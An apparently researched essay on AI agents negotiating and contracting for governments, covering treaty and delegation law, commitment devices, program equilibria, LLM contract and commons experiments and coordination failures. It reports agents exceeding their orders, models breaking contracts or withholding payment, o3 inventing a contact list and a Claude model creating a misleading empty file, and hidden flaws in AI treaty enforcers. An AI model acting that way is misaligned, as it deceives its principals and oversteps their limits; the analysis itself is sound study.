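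Suppose an upstream state's energy ministry lets an agent operate a dam, and the agent opens the gates wider than its orders allow and floods farms across the border. The ministry is an organ of the state and chose to act through the agent, which is probably not an organ itself. If the flood broke an international obligation, the state would owe reparation even if it could show that the orders forbade opening the gates that wide.

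The same rule doesn't turn an unauthorised acceptance into a treaty. The Commission's commentary separates responsibility for conduct from authority to make commitments. An agent that promises more than it is authorised to may have done nothing wrongful, in which case no reparation is due.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a private company runs the agent for the state. The company's conduct counts as the state's only under certain conditions, such as when the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes agents that would obey the text of a treaty, includes state responsibility among the legal questions such agents raise.

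### Agreements inside one country

Public bodies in the same country often make agreements with each other, but many are not contracts a court would enforce. British central departments usually rely on memoranda of understanding because they are legally parts of the same Crown. In the United States, the Economy Act lets one federal agency buy goods or services from another. The head of the buying agency must decide that the order is in the government's interest and that no company could supply the same thing as conveniently or cheaply. An AI agent could gather the prices, but the law requires an official to make the decision.

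*United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) addressed how far an agency can pass on such a decision. Congress had told the commission to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with competitors. The commission left some of these decisions to state regulators. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held this unlawful. It said that federal officials may generally delegate to their subordinates, but not to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", without evidence that Congress allowed it.

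The court worried that the public would lose track of who was responsible, and that outsiders might pursue their own aims. It still allowed agencies to get facts or advice from outsiders, and to make a permit conditional on another body's approval. For example, the official in charge of a national seashore could require drivers to get a permit from the neighbouring town first.

*When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (Stephenson, 2021) illustrates the rule with a law that gives a decision to the Attorney General. She may normally hand it to her deputy, but not to someone outside the Justice Department. An AI agent is neither a deputy nor an outsider in any ordinary sense. An agency that runs its own agent under detailed limits can argue that its officials are deciding and that the agent is a tool. The argument is weaker if the officials promise to accept whatever price a neutral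 mediator proposes, since someone else may then have made the decision.

English courts apply a similar rule even between ministers. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), the housing minister had refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because he had in effect let the agriculture minister decide. An energy ministry might have the same problem if it told its agent to accept any release date the agriculture ministry's agent insisted on.

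Agreements within a federation can have more force. American states can make compacts with each other, usually through their legislatures and often with the consent of Congress. In 1987, the US Supreme Court held that it could order New Mexico to compensate Texas, in water or money, for delivering too little water under their Pecos River compact. An agent could not make such a compact, but it might help run one, and its mistakes could then lead to a lawsuit.

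### How commercial law treats automated deals

Commercial law is much more permissive about software making deals. In 2024 the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact as it stands or adapt. The commission published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed what the software did. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, Article 7 attributes the software's actions to whoever used it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

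Article 8, which is optional, makes a narrow exception. The other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a ministry buys 90 chairs from the same supplier every year, and one year its agent orders 9,000. If a fault that nobody could have foreseen caused the order, the supplier probably can't insist on delivering them all.

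Many countries may adopt these rules. Over 100 jurisdictions have adopted the commission's 1996 model law on electronic commerce, and the Commonwealth has drafted a model law to help its members adopt the newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

The Model Law covers only contracts, so it gives nobody the power to commit a state to a treaty. Public bodies also face limits on their authority that companies don't. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), the US Supreme Court held that a federal insurer did not have to cover a crop that its regulations excluded, even though its local representatives had told the farmers the crop was insured. Anyone who deals with the US government takes the risk that an official has exceeded her authority.

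A public body's decision may also require a person to have reached a conclusion. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive most of the interest he owed. He paid the sum in the letter, but the tax office later asked for the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had decided to waive it. The third thought this approach was outdated because computers now help make so many decisions. Under Article 5 of the Model Law, by contrast, the lack of human review cannot be the only reason to reject a contract.

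### A ceiling that falls during the talks

Suppose officials downstream authorise their agent to pay up to 60 for water, and the agent reads its mandate once, on Monday. Heavy rain on Wednesday cuts the water's value from 70 to 35, so the officials halve the ceiling to 30, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. On Friday it agrees to pay 48, which is 18 above the new ceiling and 13 more than the water is worth.

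| Who made the deal | Does the price of 48 stand? | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, through agents alone | No, unless downstream confirms it | Reject the deal before paying or using the water |
| Two states, with an authorised official's signature | Almost certainly | Ask to renegotiate, or try to prove fraud or error |
| Two ministries under one cabinet | Only if the cabinet lets it | Take the dispute to the cabinet |
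| A ministry and a company, under the Model Law | Probably | Use Article 8, where the country has enacted it |

In the second row, the official has full powers and signs on Friday without having heard about the new ceiling. Under Article 47 of the Vienna Convention, a specific restriction on a representative's authority doesn't undo her consent unless the other state knew of the restriction before she gave it. Downstream had good reason to keep its ceiling secret, but it could have protected itself without revealing the figure by telling upstream at the start that no price was final until the ministry had confirmed it in writing that day.

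Downstream's other arguments look weak. Its mistake was about its own instructions and was preventable, upstream did nothing fraudulent, and an internal spending limit is unlikely to count as a fundamental rule that other states should have noticed. If downstream finds a ground for invalidity, it has to raise it promptly, because a state that knows the facts and carries on with the treaty can lose the right to object. Upstream can dispute the claim, and there may be no court that can settle it.

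Even without a signature, the downstream government may still be liable. If the upstream government has already released the water, it can argue that it relied on the agent's acceptance, though this would be harder to win than a claim under a treaty. Two ministries in the same position could ask the cabinet to cancel the deal or split the loss, which makes an agent's mistake much easier to fix.

For the last row, suppose the agent was buying pumps from a company at the same prices. The ministry knew that its agent checked the mandate only once, so it could reasonably have expected the agent to use an old limit. The ministry would probably fail the first condition of Article 8, and also the second if nothing had alerted the company. An American federal agency might still not be bound if the new ceiling was a legal limit on its authority, and the company would then bear the loss.

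### Does a human signature solve the problem?

Requiring an authorised person to sign whatever agents negotiate is a safeguard that settles who consented, but the signatory may have little idea what she is approving. Suppose agents draft a 20-page agreement for each of the thirty canals. At three minutes a page, she would need 30 hours to read all 600 pages. If she had four hours before the signing, she could read 80 of them.

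A state can't withdraw its consent to a treaty because its minister didn't have time to read the text. If a downstream state's minister signs a treaty without reading it, the upstream state can still rely on her signature, but the signature doesn't protect downstream farmers from a bad clause she missed.

American agency law requires more of the person who approves. In the telephone case, the commission had kept the power to review the state regulators' decisions, but the D.C. Circuit gave this little weight because nobody could tell when, or whether, a review would happen. The court also warned that an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld an arrangement in which a private company calculates figures for a telephone subsidy. According to the legal archive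 Oyez, the commission reviews the figures and revises them if necessary before using them. An official who approves an agent's draft should likewise have the time and power to change it. An approval given without real review would still be hard to challenge, because American courts seldom let anyone question officials about how carefully they read a file.

Defenders of the signature can reply that officials already sign what their staff negotiated. No trade minister reads every tariff line in a treaty, and nobody thinks this makes the treaty less valid. This is a good reply as long as staff still read the text. A lawyer has read the clause on disputes and a hydrologist the one on dry years, and either could have told the minister not to sign. If one agent negotiates the text, a second checks it and a third writes the minister's summary, perhaps no person has read either clause.

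Human staff also miss errors, and an agent that compares every clause with the mandate might catch more of them than a tired lawyer. But it would not have caught the price of 48 if it was also using Monday's mandate. It seems reasonable to let the minister sign without reading everything, provided that someone who can stop the deal has read each part that matters and knows the current limits. A ministry could check whether this happens by occasionally slipping in a draft that breaks the mandate and seeing whether anyone sends it back.

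## Can AI agents make promises between governments more credible?

A treaty that the right minister has read and signed can still fail. As in the earlier three-year example, doubt about a rising state's promises can be enough to start a war. AI agents could help if they made such promises hard to break, though the same methods would make threats hard to take back.

### A promise that would prevent a war

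Suppose states A and B both claim an offshore gas field that will earn 1 billion in each of two periods. A war in the first period would give the winner the income from both periods and cost each side 0.1 billion. B has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, but A is building a navy, and B's chance will fall to 0.3 by the second period.

War now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 to B and 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A. If they keep the peace, A can give B at most the whole first period's income, which is 1. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to B, so A can make a final offer of 0.2 and B will do no better by fighting. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to B, which is less than 1.3, so B attacks now.

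If A could bind itself today to pay 0.35 in the second period, B would get 1.35 and A would keep 0.65, and both would do better than in a war. The same is true of any binding promise between 0.3 and 0.5.

A needs to make a promise only because it can't pay more now. If it had a spare 0.15, it could pay B that amount today, and B would reach 1.35 without having to trust anyone. Binding promises therefore matter most when the money needed to secure peace doesn't exist yet.

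An automatic transfer is one way to bind A. The gas buyers could pay into an account in a third country, where a program that neither state can change sends 35 per cent to B. A would then have to fight to stop the payments, whereas without the account A would hold the income and B would have to fight to get more than 0.2. A war in the second period would be worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to A, less than the 0.65 it already gets, so A has no reason to start one. A promise of 0.45 would be less secure, because it would leave A with only 0.55, less than the 0.6 from war.

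A might still find a way around the account, perhaps by selling gas secretly to other buyers. Even if A would then pay only 0.2, B prefers peace as long as it thinks the chance of getting the full 0.35 is above two-thirds.

An ordinary program can divide a payment, but an AI agent would be more useful where a promise requires judgement, such as deciding whether sales fell because of a storm or because A was diverting gas. The drawback is that B can't easily predict every judgement an agent will make, whereas it can read the rule a program uses to divide a payment.

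### Promises that depend on the other side

Often both states have to keep a promise at the same time. Suppose states A and B agree to limit their navies. If both comply, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each state does better by cheating, yet both do better if they both comply than if they both cheat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

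A conditional commitment, which binds government A only if government B is bound too, can make compliance stable. An unconditional promise from A doesn't help, because B can then cheat safely. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that legal contracts are conditional in this way. It also gives an example in which conditional commitments hurt outsiders. When sellers all promise to match their competitors' prices, each of them does best by charging customers the monopoly price.

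The joint plans in the simulation by Zhu and colleagues were also conditional commitments, since a plan bound the agents only if all of them accepted it. In one game, an agent could gain 2 only by making the other lose 1, so no single step could benefit both. When the agents could commit to several steps at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained a net 1 every two steps. A deal over the gas field has to cover both periods for a similar reason.

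Software allows a stricter condition, because one program can read another before acting. In *Program equilibrium* (2011), van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge trace this idea to Howard in 1988 and credit Tennenholtz with developing it formally in 2004. Each side submits a program that receives the other side's code and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, neither side can do better by submitting a different program.

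The simplest such program complies if the other program is an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise. If A and B both submit it in the navy example, each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program cheats and B gets at most 1. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that the "programs" in this theory can also be model weights, company bylaws or constitutions, as long as the other side can inspect them.

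In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle". If A's contractor names a variable differently from B's, two programs that would otherwise behave identically will cheat each other. Researchers have proposed two main remedies.

- A program can search for a mathematical proof, up to a set length, that the other program will comply, and cheat if it finds none. This seems circular when two copies meet, since each complies only after proving that the other does. But Duclaux and colleagues describe an earlier result that, with a long enough search, both copies find the proof and comply. The other side can never exploit such a program.
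- A program can run the other one to see how it behaves. Two programs that did this to each other might never stop, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed one that occasionally complies outright and otherwise copies what the other program would do against it. If it complies outright 5 per cent of the time, a chain of such simulations ends after 20 on average.

Reading code proved difficult in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the best performers did not use this ability because their programmers found code analysis so unreliable. Language models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 short programs and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model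 was right 88 per cent of the time when the programs' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every other name in the code was also scrambled.

Newer models would probably score higher, but misjudging one program in eight would be far too many errors for a naval treaty. Most of these programs also came from a public library, so nobody had written them to fool the reader. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to deceive their opponents, the agents wrote programs that used feints, but they earned little more than their opponents did.

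Engineers can inspect a short program. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and even an engineer who has all of them can't work out what the model will do in every situation. It seems sensible for governments to let a language model negotiate and draft the rule, but to put the promise itself in a short program that both sides' engineers can read. Partial access could also help, since in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs could sustain more cooperation when they had more information about each other.

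### When agents wrote their own contracts

Several experiments have let language models propose contracts and then play games under them. The broadest, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ran six models through four games like the prisoner's dilemma. When the agents played once with no way to commit, the recent models nearly always cheated. The researchers then tried several ways to encourage cooperation. In the table, 0 per cent is the result if everyone cheats and 100 per cent is the result if everyone cooperates.

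| Arrangement | How it works | Share of the joint gain achieved | Share after better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but agents see records of past behaviour | 23–32% | Not measured |
| Repetition | The same agents play for an unknown number of rounds | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | Agents may let a third party with a published plan act for them | 70% | 100% |
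| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each does | 80% | Nearly 100% |

For the last column, the researchers simulated a population of users who gradually switched to whichever models earned more. The results suggest that contracts and mediators would keep working as agents got better at pursuing their own interests.

In the navy example, a contract could require a state that cheats to pay 3 to the other. A state that cheated alone would then keep 2 of its 5, less than the 3 it gets by complying. The experiment's software collected this payment automatically, but governments have no equivalent mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues also note that the outcome in which everyone rejects the contract and cheats remains stable, so agents still have to choose to sign.

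The wording of a contract can matter as much as having one. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board where each step required a chip of a particular colour. On some boards, neither agent could finish unless the other provided chips for some of its steps. Agents could promise a chip for a later step and then break the promise. Without contracts, they broke 32 per cent of such promises on average, ranging from 1 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 per cent for a small Qwen model.

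In one version, a separate model turned the agents' agreement into structured terms, both agents approved them, and software made the payments. On the boards where each agent needed the other, both finished in 79 per cent of games, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, which was vaguer, and a model decided at each turn whether the agreement covered the move. Both agents then finished in only 46 per cent of games, which was worse than with no contract.

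Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of steps, usually slightly too few to finish. But agents with ordinary-language contracts made fewer additional deals, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. Two ministries could make the same mistake with a loosely worded memorandum.

On boards where only one agent needed help, the structured contracts raised the weaker agent's average score by 68 per cent and made no significant difference to the stronger one's. A strong state might therefore see little reason to sign such a contract. In a version where agents could promise each other a share of their final points, the stronger agent gained a net 7.4 points on average by making take-it-or-leave-it demands, compared with the 20 points an agent earned for finishing.

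These agents played against copies of themselves in a simple game, so the percentages would not apply to a river treaty. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested newer models in a setting closer to dealings between sovereign states, because nothing enforced the contract. In each game, a customer and a caterer took turns paying and delivering over 11 weeks. The models played against a partner that kept its word as long as they did, and they broke the contract in 16 to 90 per cent of games, depending on the model and its role.

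The figure was highest when GPT-5.6 Sol was the customer, because it typically withheld the final payment once all the food had arrived. State A would be in the same position in the second period, as would a downstream state that had promised to pay for its water after the release.

Telling agents not to be the first to break the contract, or giving them incentives such as future business with the same partner, cut breaches to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, though the agents usually made less profit. An institution that wants an agent that keeps its word can therefore probably get one. But the counterpart can't see the agent's instructions, and officials who wanted to cheat could change them after the water arrived.

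### Could an AI enforce a settlement between rival powers?

Some people who think about advanced AI have made a much more ambitious suggestion, that powerful AI systems could end Thucydides traps by enforcing agreements that states can't enforce themselves. A Thucydides trap is the danger of war when a rising state threatens to overtake an established one, as A does in the gas example. They acknowledge that the idea is speculative, and their argument depends on three claims.

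**AI systems can construct a deal.** Rivals with completely opposed aims could still agree to a lottery instead of a war. If B received the gas field with probability 0.7, B's expected payoff would be 1.4 and A's would be 0.6, and each would avoid the 0.1 it would lose by fighting. To make sure the loser accepted the result, the two sides' AI systems could jointly train a new system to enforce it, inspect its weights, and store them where neither state could change them alone.

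Inspecting a model's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, so one side could hide a flaw in the enforcer during training. Any tool used to look for flaws would itself need checking. Supporters reply that the checks only have to be good enough to make the deal better than the alternative. In the gas example, B needed only a two-thirds chance of full payment. But such a chance is hard to estimate when the other side has a strong reason to hide a flaw and needs to hide only one.

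Leaders seem unlikely to trust the AI systems today, but supporters expect them to rely increasingly on AI to run their armed forces and economies. Leaders could then learn from the same systems why a settlement is better than going to war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

Even if A's leader trusts her own systems, B still has to believe that A will leave them in place. A could replace its agent with one given different instructions, just as a new government can replace an ambassador. The promise would have to depend on something A couldn't replace, such as the account in a third country or an enforcer under joint control.

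**The AI systems keep control of whatever enforces the deal.** The account was enough for the gas field because A would lose more by fighting than it would gain. If the field earned 3 in each period and a war still cost each side 0.1, B would need a promise of at least 1.1 to keep the peace. But in the second period, A would fight rather than pay more than 1. No promise would satisfy both unless the enforcer could stop A from winning by force, so the argument eventually involves giving AI systems control of weapons.

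States have given up some of this control before. The American states handed military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty. But a rival power may well refuse to give weapons to a system that it can't correct or switch off. If it keeps a way to take the weapons back, the other side must again rely on its good intentions.

Supporters expect small agreements to build trust for larger ones, perhaps quickly. They also warn that one side could gain a decisive lead before anyone has built a system to enforce agreements, and that faster technological change makes commitment problems worse in the meantime. Another danger they see is that a permanent settlement would reflect who held power when it was made. If the AI systems were personally loyal to a few leaders, those leaders could divide everyone else's wealth among themselves and make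 the division last.

The argument seems most convincing for limited deals, where a government would lose more than it gained by breaking them. It is weakest for disputes over a state's survival, where credible promises would do the most good.

### When threats become binding too

Suppose A and B have set up the account, and in the second period A threatens war unless B gives back part of its 0.35. B can ignore the threat, because A gets 0.65 in peace and only 0.6 from war. But if A can also bind its own military agent to attack unless B accepts 0.25, the threat becomes credible, and B does better to accept 0.25 than to fight and get 0.2.

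If B expects this from the start, it values peace at only 1.25 and attacks in the first period after all. The original deal would therefore have to ban such threats, and B would have to check that A had not hidden one in some other system, which is much harder than reading a program A has chosen to show.

Whoever makes a binding threat first also gains an advantage. Without an earlier deal, both sides would rather B get between 0.2 and 0.4 in the second period than fight. If A first binds itself to attack unless B accepts 0.21, B will accept. If B first binds itself to fight if offered less than 0.39, A will give in. Both therefore have a reason to commit quickly and publicly, perhaps before their officials have understood the dispute. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, they go to war even though neither wanted to.

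Software that can't go back on an agreement also locks in any mistakes in it. In the experiment by Sajja and colleagues, 15.1 per cent of the agreed contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. The models did not add clauses for problems such as late deliveries unless the researchers prompted them to, and those clauses did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

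Suppose the account program sends B a fixed 0.35 instead of 35 per cent of the gas field's income, and a fault halves that income to 0.5. A would keep only 0.15, while a war would be worth 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.25 to A, so the promise would give A a reason to start the war it was meant to prevent. With the 35 per cent rule, A would keep 0.325 and have no reason to fight.

A way to suspend the program would help, but if A could suspend it alone, A could also avoid paying. The two states could instead allow changes that officials on both sides approve. After the fault, B would rather accept 35 per cent of the reduced income (0.175) than fight a war worth 0.05 to it, so both states would have reason to agree to the correction.

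## How can agents that mean to cooperate still fail to coordinate?

Two states, A and B, can break an agreement by accident even when both want to keep it. Suppose the gas field takes in 1 billion and costs 0.2 billion to run. B's agent calculates B's 35 per cent share from the full 1 billion and gets 0.35 billion. A's agent deducts the running costs first and gets 0.28 billion. B may well think that A is cheating, although neither state is.

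### One word, two meanings

The same thing could happen in the reservoir talks. Suppose the two agents agree on a payment of 45 and confirm it in a message with labelled fields, one of which gives a deadline of 10 July. Upstream's engineers use "deadline" to mean the day they must open the gates, while downstream's farmers use it to mean the day the water must reach their fields. Upstream opens the gates on 10 July, and the water takes six days to arrive. By then the delay has cut its value from 70 to 40, and downstream refuses to pay 45 for it. Upstream sees from its records that the gates opened on time and concludes that downstream took the water without paying.

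"Authorised" could cause similar trouble. Downstream's agent might use it to mean that an official has approved the price, while upstream's agent thinks the finance ministry has released the funds. Reid and colleagues give both words as examples and call the failure silent because each agent acts on its own reading and neither notices a problem. They also cite Cemri and colleagues, who traced roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between the agents.

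A shared data format helps when information is missing. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a booking agent that receives a request in plain text guesses the departure airport and buys the wrong ticket. When the request comes as a form, the agent sees that field is empty and asks. But a format can't catch the mistake about the reservoir, because 10 July is a valid date.

*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) criticizes current standards for specifying how a message is laid out without checking that both agents understand its contents in the same way. These standards include the Model Context Protocol, which the US Government Publishing Office uses. One older agent language let a message name the vocabulary it used but had no way to reconcile two different vocabularies.

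One remedy is to define the fields more tightly, which works for ambiguities that somebody has thought of. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) recommends specifying units, time zones and identifiers, and checking that a step's conditions hold before an agent takes it. The deadline could become "the time at which the flow at downstream's first gauge reaches 50 cubic metres a second".

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a way to find terms that agents understand differently. The agents look at the same events and each judges whether a term applies. Here, both agents could go through the records of twenty past water releases and mark which ones met their deadline. They would disagree whenever the gates had opened on time but the water had arrived late, so "deadline" would fail the test, and they would have to use narrower terms for anything important. Terms that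 pass go into a shared vocabulary, and the agents test them again later in case their meanings have changed. However, records from twenty ordinary summers might not show what each side means by "drought".

Making every institution adopt one definition also has drawbacks. *We are not our data* (2026), by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, notes that one organisation counts only salary as income while another adds benefits, and that this difference can lead to someone being wrongly refused support. But the group also argues that organisations find it harder to fit their decisions to individual cases when somebody else sets their data standards. Two ministries could therefore keep their own definitions of income and have their agents translate between them, as long as the agents specify in each message which definition they are using.

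### A mistake that comes back as evidence

Agents that agree on what every term means can still pass on a false figure. Suppose the upstream agent misreads a gauge and reports that the mountain snow is 30 per cent below normal. The downstream agent uses that figure in its forecast, and a river commission's agent uses the forecast to issue a drought warning. The upstream agent then looks for confirmation of its reading and finds the warning. Three institutions now appear to agree, but all of them are relying on the same misread gauge.

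Something similar happened in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues recount how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When o3 asked a Claude model to look up the list, the Claude model created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

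The closest documented cases in government come from the Netherlands and did not involve language models. Dutch public bodies draw on shared registers of basic facts about citizens. NLUUG's *The Digital Cage*, the announcement of a talk about a 2018 book by Arjan Widlak and Rick Peeters, gives the example of Esther, who travels abroad too often for work and loses almost everything, from her parking permit to her right to vote. If she complained to one office and an official there checked with the others, their records would all match because they would come from the same register entry.

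A Dutch government advisory council warned in 2011 that the government assumed its register data were reliable, ignored the margin of error, and left citizens to deal with the resulting problems, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *The Dutch digital infrastructure part 2 digital misbehaviour in the future*. Nouws et al. (2022) describe two cases in which authorities falsely accused many citizens of fraud and made them repay benefits, and the citizens could not get the decisions corrected. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, analyses the Dutch childcare benefit scandal as a failure of this kind.

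These accounts are good evidence that errors in public records can spread and become very hard to remove. They don't trace an error back to the office that made it, so AI Village is still the best example of the full loop.

Asking a second agent to check the first may help less than it seems. Suppose each of two checkers misses one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a hundred gets past both. If both run on the same model and miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through. Even different models share some mistakes. According to Reid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

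A better safeguard is to attach the original source to every figure. Upstream's agent could then see that the drought warning was based on its own gauge and send someone to look at the snow. Agents that check a figure could also give their answers before they see anyone else's. When an office finds an error, it needs to tell everyone who copied the figure, which it can do only if it knows who they are.

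### When everyone reacts alike

Agents can also fail to coordinate when the information they share is correct. Suppose ten provinces can apply to a national drought fund of 100 million, and each uses an agent built on the same model. On Monday the weather service forecasts a dry summer. By noon each agent has applied for 20 million, so the applications total twice what the fund holds. Officials working separately would probably have spread their applications over several weeks, and some would have waited to see whether it rained.

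Warning the agents about one another may not help. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave groups of 50 GPT agents a tip about which road to take. When the researchers added one sentence saying others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Two other model families shifted the same way, but less completely. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes, compared with 44 for the people. In the drought fund, a similar warning might make all ten provinces hold back at once and leave money unspent while crops fail.

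Giving each agent something different to act on did help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents competed for a service, and telling them how many others were competing did not stop them from making the same choice. Groups in which each agent received a different number completed more jobs than groups in which all agents received the same one, although both chose the service about equally often overall. The drought fund could create such differences deliberately by giving each province its own application date, with an exception for emergencies.

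Buying different models seems a less dependable remedy. Reid and colleagues recommend it to guard against shared errors, but *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that a more diverse mix of models made dangerous overloads more likely when a resource was scarce. The agents in that experiment did not know the resource's limit or how many others wanted it. A government fund could publish both, so the result may not apply there, but it is a reason to test a mixture of models before relying on it.

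Similar tools might also narrow the range of positions at multilateral talks. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, Pérez-Hernández warns that if every delegation uses them, framings and wording could converge, and the talks could lose the friction between worldviews that makes them productive. He is a diplomat who has experimented with such agents, but he gives no measurements.

He also suggests that diplomats test a draft on simulated delegations before they propose it. If forty delegations used the same simulator, they might all drop the same phrases before the talks began. But each delegation gives its agent a different mandate, which should keep the main national positions apart. Positions seem most likely to converge on minor issues where a small delegation has no settled view and accepts whatever the model suggests. Researchers could check whether delegations' opening statements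 became more alike after they adopted these tools. Some convergence might be welcome because it would make agreement easier, but the final text could then overlook a problem that none of the models identified.

### Sharing a stock that grows back

A drought fund runs out once a year, whereas overuse can destroy a fishery or an aquifer for good. Economists call such a resource a commons. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit, so they can safely take 10 tons each a month. If each takes 12, they leave 40, which grows to 80. The next month they leave 20, which grows to 40, and in the third month they empty the lake.

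Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, for 12 months at a time. GPT-4o made the resource last all 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent and GPT-4-turbo in 40 per cent. Most of the smaller models never did. Agents that could talk to each other overused the resource 21 per cent less. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3 per cent.

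Those models are now old, and later ones have done better in some versions of the simulation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models could influence weaker ones in the same group to fish more sustainably. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to reason did better than general models of similar size.

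Unequal power can undo this progress. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) had four agents share a pool of money that regrew like the fish. In two versions, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds.

| Model | Equal agents | Last mover has the same limit as the others | Last mover may take everything left |
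|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 40 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each figure comes from only five runs. The agents also had less to gain by taking more than they would in GovSim, because they shared whatever stayed in the pool. An agent that took another 3 dollars gained 1 point directly but lost 0.75 from its share of the remainder, for a net gain of only 0.25. The drop for GPT-5 is still striking. An institution that controls a dam is in much the same position as the last mover, since it can see what everyone else has drawn and decide what to do with the rest.

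Even agents of equal standing can fail to coordinate when a resource is scarce. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw electricity from a shared reserve without being able to communicate. The researchers tested small or fast models from three companies. All of them preserved the reserve when it could refill as fast as the agents needed power, and overdrew it when it couldn't. Even then, the agents could have sustained it, for example by cutting their demand. According to the researchers' calculations, even purely self-interested users would have done so if they had given enough weight to later rounds. The agents therefore gave later rounds too little weight, which hurt their own supply as well.

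Letting agents make rules helped a little. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, extended the fishing game so that agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, eight newer models completed all 12 rounds with no agent starving in 52.5 per cent of runs without laws and 75 per cent with them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 53.3 per cent, because agents could not starve in GovSim. At least one agent survived to the end in 72.5 per cent of runs without laws and 85 per cent with them.

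When the lake could no longer feed everyone, laws made almost no difference (0 against 2.5 per cent). A common treasury with some savings raised the figure to 27.5 per cent, mostly because agents voted to share the money. A river commission could build up a similar fund in wet years.

### Rules for a shared river

People have often managed a commons better than these agents did. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had kept fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems going for generations, and in 1990 she set out eight conditions that they tended to meet. The table applies these conditions to five districts that draw on one reservoir through a shared system.

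| Ostrom's condition | In the shared system | Could software provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only listed districts may draw water | Yes, by refusing requests from other agents |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Limits rise and fall with the water level | Yes, once officials agree on a formula |
| Users can help change the rules | Districts propose changes and vote on them | Partly: agents can draft and test a rule, but officials must accept it |
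| Monitoring | Every district can see what the others took | Mostly, if someone maintains the gauges |
| Penalties that start small | A warning, then a smaller share, then suspension | Yes, if the system controls the gates |
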